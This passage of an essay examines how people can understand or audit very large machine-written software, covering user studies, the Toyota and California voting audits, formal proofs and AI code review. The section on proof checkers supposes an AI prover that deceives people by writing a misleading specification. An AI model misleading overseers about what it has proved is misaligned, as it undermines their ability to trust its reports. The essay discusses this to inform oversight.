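Programs with loops have the opposite problem. The nine-line sorting routine makes about 50 million comparisons on a list of 10,000 amounts. Nobody could step through them all, but a programmer can understand the routine by reasoning about its loops. Working through every step is therefore too strict a test of understanding for some programs. A person can also pass this test, like the test of predicting outputs, without seeing what the code is for.

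Researchers often just limit the size of the program. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) limits the depth of its decision trees and searches for short formulas. A machine can easily apply limits like these, but somebody still has to test whether people understand the results.

### Rules that people could use but not discover

Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) ran such a test in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, using programs written by inductive logic programming, in which a computer searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples. They define a program's comprehensibility for a group of people as how accurately, on average, those people can apply it to new cases after studying it briefly and without looking at it again. Their standard for success, which came from the AI researcher Donald Michie, is that people who study what the machine has learned must do better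 than people who study only the examples.

In one experiment, 43 students saw data about an invented chemistry. The hidden rule was the definition of a grandparent, with chemical terms in place of family ones. Twenty-two students first tried to work out the rule from examples, and only one succeeded. The 21 who failed averaged 1.76 out of 7 on questions about new cases. After they saw the four rules that the machine had found, their average rose to 5.24. Practice alone can't explain the improvement, because the students who saw the rules from the start averaged 4.33.

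This is good evidence that a machine can find rules that people can use but would struggle to discover. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that machines that do scientific research should aim for the same standard. The evidence is limited, though, because the students already knew Prolog, the language of the rules, and had only four rules to learn.

The other experiment, with 78 students, tested whether an extra definition makes a program easier to understand. One version defined a great-grandparent using only "father" and "mother", which took eight rules, one for each combination across three generations. Another first defined a parent as a father or a mother, and needed only three rules in all. Students scored slightly higher with the shorter version, but only when the names were meaningless and they answered the questions before trying to name the relation. That difference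 was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

Students had the most trouble with the program for "ancestor", which had four rules with or without the extra definition. It was recursive, meaning it referred to itself: an ancestor is a parent, or a parent of an ancestor. Only 32 of the 78 students identified the relation, compared with 54 for great-grandparent. Every student saw "ancestor" last, so tiredness may have contributed. Still, a system that selected programs only by length would have chosen the four recursive rules over the eight repetitive ones, which were probably easier to follow.

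### When explanations help or harm

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, tested whether learned rules could also make people worse at a task. They disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game, in which players win by taking all three territories on an island or three with the same resource. A program called MIPlain learned rules for positions where a player could win in one, two or three moves. Its two-move rule, in terms of noughts and crosses, is to make a move that gives you two lines, each with two of your marks and an empty square, and leaves your opponent with no such line.

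The researchers proposed a "cognitive window" with two conditions:

1. The rules must be simple enough to learn. If the number of possible programs of that size is more than people can search through, the explanation will do harm.
2. Applying the rules must take less mental work than solving the problem from basic knowledge. Otherwise, the explanation won't help.

For the first condition, they estimate the number of possible programs as mⁿ × p^((1+j)n), where n is the number of rules, m is the number of templates a rule can follow, p is the number of basic relations it can use, and j is the most conditions it can have. With four templates, two relations and two conditions, each extra rule multiplies the total by 32, so there are 1,024 possible programs with two rules, about a million with four and about 34 billion with seven. For the second condition, they add up the symbols in every expression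 a person would have to evaluate.

Researchers recruited 90 people online and compared 58 whose first scores were neither very high nor very low. All practised on positions and saw the right answers, and half also got explanations in words and pictures.

| Winning position | Simple enough to learn? | Less work to apply? | Effect of explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move | Yes | No | No clear effect |
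| Two moves | Yes | Yes | Better scores than without them |
| Three moves | No, seven rules when written out | Yes | Scores fell after training |

These results fit the window, but they are weak evidence for its exact limits. The researchers measured how much of the three-move strategy participants could describe in writing and used this to estimate how many rules people could learn. They then used that estimate to explain why the three-move explanation did harm in the same experiment. A better test would set the limit first, then check it with new people on a new task. The researchers also found no consistent effect in three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses, and a trial with students compared only nine people.

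Later trials have had mixed results. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) summarises a follow-up in which a series of explanations helped people rediscover merge sort, an efficient way to sort a list. It also reports a new trial, in which the researchers taught people to find a fault in an electrical circuit by choosing the test guaranteed to rule out the most possibilities. They then tested whether people could use the same strategy to find a blockage in water pipes or a number in a sorted list.

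The analysis covered 144 people. Forty learned without explanations, 62 got explanations that language models had written from learned rules, and 42 got short explanations written by experts. The planned comparisons found no significant effect on any of the three tasks. In a further analysis of the 56 people who had done well on their first question, those with the experts' explanations did better on circuits, while the language models' explanations made no clear difference. The researchers divided the data in several ways, so this result needs to be tested again. Language models acting as judges had preferred the machine-written explanations to hand-written ones from earlier studies, so their ratings were a poor guide to what would help people learn.

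### Seeing the workings and missing the mistake

People also need to notice when a program is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether they do in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model was a formula that used either two or eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some people saw the formula.

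In the first experiment, people who saw the two-fact formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its advice no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-fact model. Following it more closely would have helped them, since the model was usually more accurate than they were.

The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the formula gave estimates closer to this prediction than people who couldn't, even though the formula could have shown them the error. A second experiment with lower prices had the same result.

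Two later experiments suggest that people had overlooked the odd apartment because they had too much to look at. In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected its mistakes better than those who saw it in the first two experiments. In the fourth, a note pointed out unusual apartments, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared. Similarly, some code reviewers found a security fault only after a warning.

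The experiments show that people can predict a model's usual output well and still miss a case where it goes wrong, so a search for programs that are easy to simulate wouldn't necessarily find ones whose mistakes are easy to catch. The experiments don't show that hiding code would help reviewers. The participants weren't programmers, and most could have done the formula's arithmetic on paper.

### Shorter code and more functions

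Library learning could make large programs easier to understand by replacing repeated code with functions. *DreamCoder* (2020) is the best-known example. It solves a set of tasks by writing small programs, then adds patterns that recur in those programs to its language as new functions. It also trains a neural network to predict which functions a new task will need, then tries more tasks with the larger language. Its developers tested it in eight domains and hoped that such systems would build knowledge that people could interpret and reuse.

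Systems usually choose functions by how much they shorten the programs found so far. *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues, 2026) gives a standard formula, which multiplies each new function's size by the number of programs that can use it and adds up the results. Finding the best set of functions is hard even in simple cases, so systems approximate it.

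Consider a 20-line fragment that appears in several places. If a machine turns it into a function, the 20 lines appear once and each use takes one line:

| Uses | Lines before | Lines after | Lines saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 70 | 930 |
| 2 | 40 | 22 | 18 |

In both cases, the reader has one more function to learn. She has to find out what it does, remember its name and know when it might fail. Suppose this costs her as much effort as reading another 30 lines. She still gains the equivalent of 900 lines if the function has fifty uses, but she loses 12 if it has two. The standard formula gives both functions a positive score, since it subtracts nothing for learning them. (A team might want the second function anyway, because a programmer who finds a mistake in it has to fix it only once.)

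Machines can also build functions on top of other functions. Suppose one function has 20 lines, and each of nine others consists of two calls to the one before it. The ten functions total 38 lines, but the last would have 10,240 if written out in full. To understand exactly what it does, a reader has to learn the nine functions below it first. The three-move rule in the Island Game was a small example of this, because it used the two-move rule.

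A reader could skip the lower functions if each had a clear name and a description she could trust. A function like "parent" is easy to learn because people already have the idea, but a function a machine chose because it saves lines may not match any idea people have.

More recent systems address parts of this problem. *VeriBase* (2026) explains that Stitch finds shared patterns more efficiently, while LILO combines Stitch with a language model and documents the functions it creates. This documentation could make the functions much easier to learn, provided it is accurate. But systems don't always reuse what they add to a library. LEGO-Prover, which writes mathematical proofs, collects small proven results for later use. *VeriBase* cites another study that found little reuse of these results and no measurable improvement when the computing budget was controlled. A person would have to learn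 many results to understand such a library, and would gain little because they are rarely reused.

Hernandez Cano and colleagues tested how people choose their own functions. Sixty people built patterns on a grid and could save any intermediate pattern for later. In one of the two experiments, the patterns came in groups of four that shared a hidden part. The patterns people saved most often in that experiment were more useful across the whole series of tasks than those chosen by a method like DreamCoder's, which looked only at past solutions. People seem to have anticipated what they would need. The tasks involved drawing patterns, though, and nobody tested whether a newcomer could understand another person's saved patterns.

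### Adding human effort to the search

A program synthesizer could take into account how hard each program would be for people to learn. Among the programs that meet the specification, it would choose the one with the lowest value of L + wH, where L is the program's length, H is the estimated effort of learning it, and w is the weight given to that effort. If w were zero, it would choose the shortest one.

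Researchers have long had versions of this idea. Ai and colleagues mention an early program that learned chess endgames and limited each definition to about seven rules, based on Miller's estimate of memory capacity. Muggleton and colleagues ended their paper hoping that machines would one day search for rules that are easy to understand. The main difficulty is measuring H.

A machine could count new functions and measure how deeply they depend on each other. This would take little compute, but like a complexity score, it would not account for names or what the reader already knew.

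Testing people would be more reliable, but far too slow to do for every candidate. The chemistry experiment took each student about 20 minutes. At that rate, testing one program on 20 people would take nearly seven hours of their time, and testing 10,000 programs would take about 67,000.

Researchers could instead test people on a few hundred programs and train a model to predict the results for others. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) did something like this with short mathematical formulas. People answered multiple-choice questions about a formula's output and how it would behave as one variable changed. The researchers used the answers to develop a score to help find formulas that people could interpret. Such a score is closer to measuring H than a symbol count, but a formula is much simpler than a program with dozens of functions.

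Replacing people with language models, or just asking people for ratings, would be cheaper still, but neither is a safe substitute for testing people. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a language model can predict another model's output without using the explanation it is supposed to rely on, so its success wouldn't show that the explanation would help a person. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) tested five kinds of explanation on people and found that their ratings didn't predict which ones helped them.

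Even if H could be measured accurately, reducing it would involve sacrifices. The easiest program to understand may be slow, as bubble sort is on a long list. It may also leave out something that matters. The shop's payment function would be easier to learn without the pause, so a machine trying to reduce H might delete it unless the specification mentioned the bank's limit. Some tasks are also complicated in themselves. If a country has 400 tax rules, a correct tax program has to apply all 400, however it is divided into functions.

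A team could also fix the vocabulary in advance. *Synthesizing DSLs for Few-Shot Learning* (2025) describes a method for deciding whether there is a set of functions in which every problem has a solution, without starting from finished programs and looking for what they share. If a team limited that set to 200 well-documented functions, new programmers would know what they had to learn. But some programs would be longer, and the machine might find no solution to some problems.

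Nobody seems to have tested any of these methods by having people work with a program of even a few thousand lines. In a useful experiment, a machine would write the same medium-sized system twice, once to be as short as possible and once to be easy to learn. Programmers new to the system would then each get one version to explain, change and check for faults.

A rough calculation shows how much such a method might have to achieve. A million-line system made up of 20-line functions has 50,000 of them. If a maintainer could learn ten a day and forgot none, she would need about 23 years at 220 days a year. If library learning cut the system to a tenth of its length and functions stayed the same size, she would need a little over two years. Ten a day is only a guess, and she would probably learn more slowly if each function depended on several others she had to learn first.

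## What can an audit establish when no one can understand the whole system?

An organisation that wants to rely on a million-line system can't wait years for somebody to learn all its functions. It can commission an audit, an examination meant to justify a stated claim about the system. How much of the system the auditors have to understand depends on the claim.

### Three claims about a shop's software

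Suppose a shop's owner asks an auditor whether her software is safe. The auditor might report one of these:

- A named fault is absent. For example, no part of the program puts text typed by a customer straight into a database command.
- A stated property holds. For example, the software never pays the same invoice twice.
- The system does nothing unexpected.

To show that a specific fault is absent, the auditor has to know what it looks like and check every place it could occur. She doesn't need to know what the shop sells or why the code is divided the way it is. Software can do much of the searching, but she still has to judge the lines around each match.

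No single pattern in the code identifies every way an invoice could be paid twice. The shop might retry a payment because the bank's reply got lost, run two copies of the payment function at once, or enter one invoice under two numbers. To rule out double payment, the auditor has to decide what counts as the same invoice, then find all the code that can affect a payment. That might be a few thousand lines if information hiding ensures that only one module can send money, but otherwise it could be most of the system.

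To check that the system does nothing unexpected, an auditor would have to know everything it can do and which of those things would surprise the people who rely on it. The owner expects her software not to send customers' addresses to a competitor or stop working on 29 February, but she has never listed such expectations and couldn't list them all. If somebody did list every expectation, the claim that the system does nothing unexpected would become a very long stated property.

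All of these claims are easier to refute than to support. One duplicate payment refutes the claim that a system never pays an invoice twice, and an auditor who finds one can ignore the rest of the code. This helps explain why two well-known audits, one of a car's software and one of a voting system, ended so differently.

### Toyota's throttle software

In 2010, American regulators asked NASA whether faulty electronics could have caused unintended acceleration in Toyota cars. Thirty NASA engineers worked on the question for ten months, according to Tech Briefs' *CodeSonar, Coverity Prevent, and Uno software*. The software team had about four of those months, from mid-April to mid-August. NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* reports that the team concentrated on the four-cylinder 2005 Camry because Camrys of that year had a consistently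 high rate of complaints. The engine control software had about 257,000 lines in its main source files, excluding comments, which were in Japanese.

The team was in effect testing a stated property, that the computer doesn't open the throttle wide unless the driver asks for it. It used several methods:

- Static analysis tools look for suspicious patterns in code without running it. One tool, Coverity, gave 418 warnings. The categories listed for another, CodeSonar, add up to about 4,200, including 962 places where the program might write past the end of a piece of memory. The team inspected the warnings in the source code and found none that could cause unintended acceleration.
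- A model checker explores every possible execution of a simplified version of a program. The team built such versions of the modules it thought most likely to be responsible, which handled the pedal, the other sensors and the throttle motor. The checker found some potential problems, but all of them needed unrealistic delays, and the team couldn't connect any of them to unintended acceleration.
- The team also built working models of the throttle and cruise control, and compared them with simulators and real cars.

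NASA relied heavily on the people who had made the software. Its engineers met Toyota's several times a day, submitted more than 100 formal requests, and asked most questions more than once to be sure they had understood the answers. Toyota flew in specialists from Japan for a week or two at a time. Naur thought people acquire the theory of a program through this kind of contact with the people who wrote it, but a synthesized system may have no such people for auditors to consult.

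NASA's team found no software cause. When the U.S. Department of Transportation announced the results, Secretary Ray LaHood said, "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas." NASA's engineers had been more careful. The Legal Examiner quotes them as writing that, given the system's complexity, "it is not realistic to prove that the ETCSi cannot cause UAs" (ETCS-i is the throttle system, and a UA is an unintended acceleration). They added that the absence of proof didn't vindicate the system, and that two faults could in theory combine to cause unintended acceleration.

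NASA's result was also about a particular kind of event. IEEE Spectrum's *NASA Can't Find Unintended Acceleration Causes in Toyota's Electronic Throttle Control System* says that the engineers were looking for throttle openings of more than 25 degrees. According to a critical report for Safety Research & Strategies (2011), they mostly considered large openings that left no fault code, although drivers had described a variety of incidents. Experts working for people who sued Toyota later concluded that the code contained bugs that could cause unintended acceleration. They were arguing for one side, but their conclusion is compatible with what NASA wrote, though not with what LaHood said.

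### California's voting machines

In 2007, California's Secretary of State, Debra Bowen, commissioned the University of California to examine three voting systems. Wagner's *Report on the California top-to-bottom review* lists separate teams for reading the source code, studying the documents, attacking the machines and testing their accessibility.

*Source Code Review of the Sequoia Voting System* (Blaze, Cordero and colleagues, 2007) describes a system with more than 800,000 lines of code in eight programming languages. The eight people who wrote the report had six weeks to study the code in a locked and alarmed room, and they didn't try to read it all. They estimated that a trained engineer can inspect about 100 lines an hour, and that just reading the code would have taken the team over a year. At that speed, each of the eight would need 1,000 hours, or about a year and a half at the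 660 hours of careful reading a year assumed earlier.

The auditors treated "the system is secure from tampering" as a hypothesis and looked for evidence for or against it. They focused on the parts of the code where a mistake would matter most, and ran a static analysis tool on some of the code. Once they had strong evidence that one part was vulnerable, they moved on to another.

The reviewers found that no software mechanism for sending election results or updating the machines was reliably protected against tampering. Nearly all the secret keys were fixed in the software and apparently identical everywhere, so somebody who got hold of a similar machine in another state could extract the keys that protected votes in California. The reviewers could be sure of this after understanding only a small part of the system, because good code elsewhere wouldn't make the keys secret again.

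Blaze and colleagues made no claim about which other faults the code did or didn't contain. They thought their method was particularly unlikely to reveal a back door that a programmer had deliberately hidden, and they hadn't checked that the source code matched the software running in the machines. They also wrote that finding half the problems would be a very good result for a manual review. That is less than the 60 percent assumed earlier for a careful reader.

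The reviewers of Diebold's system reached a similarly bad verdict. Rubin (2007), in *California source code study results*, thought that the reports should end the use of all three systems in public elections. California still allowed counties to use them under certain conditions. For example, if a machine crashed, officials had to take it out of service and check all of its votes by hand, according to EFF, a digital rights group. Officials can do that check without understanding the code, but they need a record that the software couldn't have altered. Sequoia's machines might not have provided such a record, because Blaze and colleagues found that someone could tamper with them to make them record both the votes and the paper trail incorrectly.

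### Proving a property

NASA and the California reviewers were looking for counterexamples. For some properties, people can prove that there are none. For example, the shop's payment function waits 0.3 seconds after each payment, so we can prove that it never sends more than 200 payments in less than a minute. Between any payment and the 200th one after it, the function waits 200 times, which takes at least 60 seconds. A shorter period can't include both payments, so it includes at most 200.

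The proof holds for every list of payments, including lists that nobody has tried. But it assumes that `wait(0.3)` never finishes early, that `send` sends only one message, and that nothing else sends payments. Running two copies of the function would violate the last assumption. The proof also doesn't show that the bank's limit is 200.

The best-known proof about a sizable piece of working software concerns seL4, an operating system kernel (the core program that decides which other programs can use which memory and devices). Its developers announced the proof in 2009. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C code and another 600 of assembly language, which is closer to the instructions a processor runs. The developers wrote a specification of about 5,000 lines and proved that the C code can't do anything the specification doesn't allow. The proof was about 200,000 lines long. The project took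 around 20 person-years, of which 11 went into the proof itself and the rest into tools and methods that later projects could use.

This proof rules out many specific kinds of fault. For example, the specification never allows the kernel to write past the end of a piece of memory, so the C code can't do it either. But the developers had to assume that the hardware worked, that the assembly language and startup code were correct, and that the compiler translated the C faithfully. They and their colleagues later removed the assumption about the compiler for some processors.

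People still have to understand the specification, which at 5,000 lines is more than half as long as the C code. An auditor might prefer a shorter statement that follows from the specification. The seL4 researchers later proved some, including that a program can't change data it has no permission to change. She can understand this statement much sooner than the kernel, although she has to know what counts as permission. To be useful to her, a specification has to fall inside something like the cognitive window that Ai and colleagues proposed, so that she can learn it and apply it with less work than reading the code would take.

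A system can still behave unexpectedly after a correct proof that it meets a detailed specification. The seL4 specification, for example, didn't cover how long operations take, and small differences in timing can sometimes reveal one program's secrets to another. If a specification for a sorting function says only that each amount must be no larger than the next, a function that always returns an empty list will meet it. The specification also has to say that the result contains the same amounts as the original list. Someone told only that the function is "proved correct" won't know whether the specification includes that requirement.

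The other problem is the amount of work required. If 8,700 lines take 11 person-years, a million lines would take about 1,260 at the same rate, compared with four to eight to read them once. The estimate could be too high, since later projects can reuse tools and ideas, or too low, since larger systems have more interactions.

### Checking a proof without trusting its author

It would take a person 500 to 1,000 hours to read 200,000 lines of proof at the usual pace for code, and she would probably miss something. A program called a proof checker can check the proof instead. Each step in a formal proof must follow from earlier ones by one of a small number of fixed rules, and the checker rejects the proof if any step breaks them.

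Solving a sudoku can take an hour, but anybody can check a completed grid in a minute or two, however the solver found the answer. Similarly, a proof checker can be much simpler than whatever found the proof. The smallest checkers have a core of a few hundred lines, which a careful person could read in an hour or two. Many people can read the same core, and anyone who doubts it can write another checker and run the proof through both.

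The prover can therefore be a language model that often makes mistakes, or even one that is trying to deceive people. The checker rejects any proof with a bad step, so nobody needs to understand a proof that passes. This could help a lot with synthesized systems, because a machine that wrote a million lines of code might also write the 23 million lines of proof that seL4's ratio suggests, and nobody would have to pay for 1,260 person-years of work.

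But the machine could still mislead people about what it has proved. Suppose it writes the specification as well as the proof, and defines "the same invoice" as one with the same number. The checker will accept a correct proof that the software never pays the same invoice twice, even if the software pays twice whenever a supplier's invoice arrives under two numbers. A person has to read that definition and know enough about the shop to see that it is wrong. Somebody also has to check the description of what each instruction in the programming language does, since the proof is really about that description. This is much less to read than the system itself, but the reader has to get it right, because no later check will catch a mistake there.

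### What tests leave open

A test runs the program on a particular input and compares the result with the right answer. If the test passes, the program works for that input, at least under the conditions of the test. The tester needs to know the right answer, but not how the code produces it.

The difficulty is that tests leave many inputs untried. A function that takes two 32-bit integers has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs, about 18 billion billion. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years. A program with 20 on/off settings has over a million combinations of settings before anyone enters any data.

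How much a set of tests shows depends on how often the fault appears. The sorting routine that never reaches its last item gives the wrong answer unless that item is the largest, so a test with ten different amounts in random order has a 90 percent chance of exposing the mistake. The running maximum that starts from 0 instead of the first item is much harder to catch because it fails only if the list contains no positive numbers. If each of ten numbers is equally likely to be positive or negative, that happens once in 1,024 lists, and there is a 38 percent chance that 1,000 random tests would all pass. A programmer who thinks of trying a list of only negative numbers would find the fault with one test, but to think of it she needs to understand something about the code or about how programs tend to go wrong.

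Random tests are almost useless against a fault that someone has hidden on purpose. If the shop's software pays twice only when an invoice is for exactly $7,316.48, testers are unlikely to try that amount. Yee and Wagner chose their bug in Pvote so that the usual pre-election test wouldn't reveal it.

Tests can also contain the same misunderstanding as the code. If an agent doesn't know about the bank's limit, it may write a payment function without a pause, then test it against a pretend bank that has no limit, and every test will pass. Somebody who reads the tests may notice that the pretend bank accepts messages at any speed, but only if she knows that the real one doesn't.

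### Reading a random sample

If nobody can read the entire system, auditors could read a random sample of it and draw conclusions about the rest. Suppose they choose 300 of the 2,000 modules at random and find none that are faulty. At 500 lines per module, that is 150,000 lines, or 375 to 750 hours of careful reading.

If a fraction p of all modules were faulty, the chance of picking 300 sound ones would be about (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.01, so the auditors can say with 95 percent confidence that at most 1 percent of the modules, or 20, are faulty. If 20 or more were faulty, a sample like this would have included at least one of them about 95 percent of the time.

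The calculation assumes that readers recognise every faulty module. If they notice only 60 percent, the chance that any particular module in the sample is faulty and that they notice it is 0.6p. The upper bound then rises to about 1.7 percent, or 33 modules. (Because the auditors read a sizable part of the system, more exact calculations give 18 and 31 instead of 20 and 33.)

Reading a sample of the modules can be very useful for finding faults that occur in many places. These may be common in synthesized systems, since a machine that makes a mistake once could repeat it throughout the code. If 200 modules contained the same mistake, a 15 percent sample would include about 30 of them, and readers who noticed the mistake in 60 percent of those would find about 18.

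Sampling is a poor way to find a rare fault. If only one module in the system is faulty, there is a 15 percent chance that it is in the sample and a 9 percent chance that anyone notices it. For a 95 percent chance of including it, the auditors would have to sample 1,900 of the 2,000 modules, which is little less work than reading them all. A single module can matter a great deal, as it did in OpenSSL. An upper bound of 20 faulty modules is reassuring if the worst any of them could do is misprint a receipt, but not if one could empty the shop's account.

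Faults between modules are even harder to find. If two modules cause a problem only in combination, the sample includes both just 2.2 percent of the time. For three modules, the chance is about 0.3 percent. Even when the sample includes all the modules involved, each looks fine on its own, so somebody has to think of comparing them. If the auditors sampled random pairs instead, most of those pairs wouldn't interact.

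NASA and the California reviewers chose what to examine closely by judging where problems were most likely or would do the most harm. This finds serious faults better than choosing at random, but it gives no upper bound on faults in the rest of the system, because the modules they chose weren't representative.

The sampling calculation also applies to tests. If 10,000 tests chosen at random from real use all pass, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. A bank that makes a million payments a day could still get 300 wrong each day, and more if customers start using the system in new ways.

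### Asking an AI to explain the code

An auditor might not need to read much code if a language model could explain it to her. White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, tested whether such explanations help. Twenty computer science students each read six pieces of Java of about 30, 45 or 70 lines. For half of the pieces, the students could ask Google's Gemini anything they liked in a separate window. They then lost access to Gemini and answered four questions about the code, which they could still see.

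Throughout, a small motor on the student's arm or shoulder vibrated every three to five seconds, and the student pressed a button as soon as they felt it. People react more slowly when another task takes up more of their attention. Students reacted 11.2 percent more slowly with Gemini, excluding periods when they were typing, but they rated their workload about the same with and without it.

Students also understood the code about equally well with and without Gemini, averaging 3.22 and 3.23 out of 4. They got full marks on more than half of the pieces of code, so the questions were probably too easy to reveal a benefit. Most professional auditors would have more experience and would be reading much more than 70 lines, so an explanation of the general structure could save them a lot of time.

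Reactions were still 6.9 percent slower during the questions, when Gemini was no longer available. White and colleagues suggest that the students had built weaker mental models and had to work harder to answer. The researchers acknowledge that greater engagement with the code could also have slowed the students' reactions.

How students used the explanations may matter more for an audit. Most used them as a guide to the code and checked them when the code seemed complicated. About a quarter substituted them for reading. One wrote that they "almost exclusively read the LLM output instead of the code". An auditor who does this is relying on the model's description of the system. If she reads in an explanation that the payment function sends every payment once, and doesn't check the code, she hasn't established that it does.

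### Faults that AI reviewers find

AI reviewers can also look for faults themselves, and in 2026 they began to find many in established software. Huxiu's *AI太会写代码，人类已经审不过来了* (2026) describes Project Glasswing, in which the AI company Anthropic and about 50 partners used Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview to search important software. Anthropic said they found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities within weeks. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities from this search in a single version of its web browser, Firefox.

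Mozilla's figure is the better evidence because Anthropic has a reason to advertise its model, while Mozilla had to admit to the faults and repair them. Firefox has been open source for over twenty years, and Mozilla pays outsiders who report security problems, so people had plenty of chances and some incentive to find these faults first. According to Huxiu, many were of a kind that top security researchers would once have needed a long time to work out. The total doesn't show how old each fault was, though, and some may have been in fairly new code.

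Other maintainers have had a worse experience with AI-generated reports. Daniel Stenberg, the creator of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended its six-year-old programme of rewards for reporting vulnerabilities because he couldn't cope with all the poor AI-generated reports. His experience shows that false alarms make work for maintainers, who have to understand the code well enough to reject a report that sounds convincing. It doesn't show how a carefully run reviewer would perform, because many of the people who sent the reports presumably hadn't checked them.

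False alarms can be worth the trouble. Suppose 20 of the 2,000 modules are faulty, and an AI reviewer flags 90 percent of the faulty modules and 5 percent of the sound ones:

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 99 | 117 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 1,881 | 1,883 |
| All modules | 20 | 1,980 | 2,000 |

Only about 15 percent of the flagged modules are faulty. But if each one takes half an hour to check, an auditor can find 18 faulty modules in about 59 hours. Reading the whole system would take her thousands of hours, and she would probably miss more faulty modules, so she has good reason to use this kind of help.

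The 1,883 modules without a flag still include two faulty ones. The auditor can't know this unless she knows that the reviewer catches 90 percent of faulty modules, and measuring that rate requires code whose faults are already known. No one can tell from Mozilla's 271 repairs how many vulnerabilities the model missed.

### When the writer is also the reviewer

A reviewer may catch a smaller share of faults if it has the same blind spots as whoever wrote the code, which could happen when the same AI product writes and reviews it. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) found 248,641 agent-written pull requests on GitHub that had at least one AI review. In 208,145 of these, or 84 percent, at least one reviewer was the same product as the writer.

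This doesn't show that the reviews were lenient. For three of the four products compared, the average number of comments was 58 to 65 percent higher when the product reviewed its own work, mostly because a few pull requests got a great many. But the number of comments doesn't show how many faults a reviewer missed, and the study didn't measure that. Choosing a different product to review the work may not help much, since two products can use the same underlying model.

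People reviewing code together can miss the same faults too, since some faults are hard for nearly everyone to find. The effect could be stronger with two copies of one model, because they learned from the same data. If the copy that wrote the code left out the pause because it had no information about the bank's limit, the copy reviewing it will probably miss the omission. By contrast, NASA's static analysis tools worked in different ways, and their warnings hardly overlapped. That is a good reason to combine an AI reviewer with a proof checker, ordinary tests and a person who knows the bank, instead of having the same model review the code again.

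Adding a person doesn't always add an independent opinion. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests without any human review fell from over 50 percent in mid-2025 to near the rate of about 14 percent for human-written ones by early 2026. But 40.1 percent of agent-written pull requests were examined only by the developer who had asked the agent for them, while 21.5 percent of human-written ones were examined only by their author. Whether agent-written code gets more or less independent review than human-written code depends on whether we count that developer as a reviewer or as the author.

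### What a verdict teaches

Reviewers say they want to think through an agent's change themselves before approving it. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports that 55.2 percent of 239 practitioners would accept their own reasoning through the critical cases as sufficient evidence for an AI-written change, compared with 28.5 percent for a human-written one. If some uncertainty remained, 43.9 percent would block the AI-written change and 19.4 percent would block the human-written one.

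Developers may be less strict in practice. Rahman and colleagues also describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues, who asked 385 developers whether to accept a revision to some code. Labelling the revision as AI-written made no clear difference, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. A reviewer's approval may therefore be least reliable for complex code, where careful review is especially important.

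An auditor can learn something from an AI reviewer's verdict if it comes with evidence she can check. Suppose the reviewer reports that the shop's software can pay an invoice twice, and lists the steps: the bank receives the payment, its reply gets lost, and the software tries again. If she runs those steps on a copy of the system and sees two payments, she understands one way the software fails, even if she knows little about the rest of the code.

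If an automated reviewer reports only that it found no faults, the person relying on the audit has nothing she can check by machine. If it claims something specific, such as that the software can't pay an invoice twice, she can ask for a proof, run it through a proof checker, and spend her time on what was proved and under what assumptions. If the reviewer can't supply a proof, her confidence has to rest on its record with other code, which may have had different faults.
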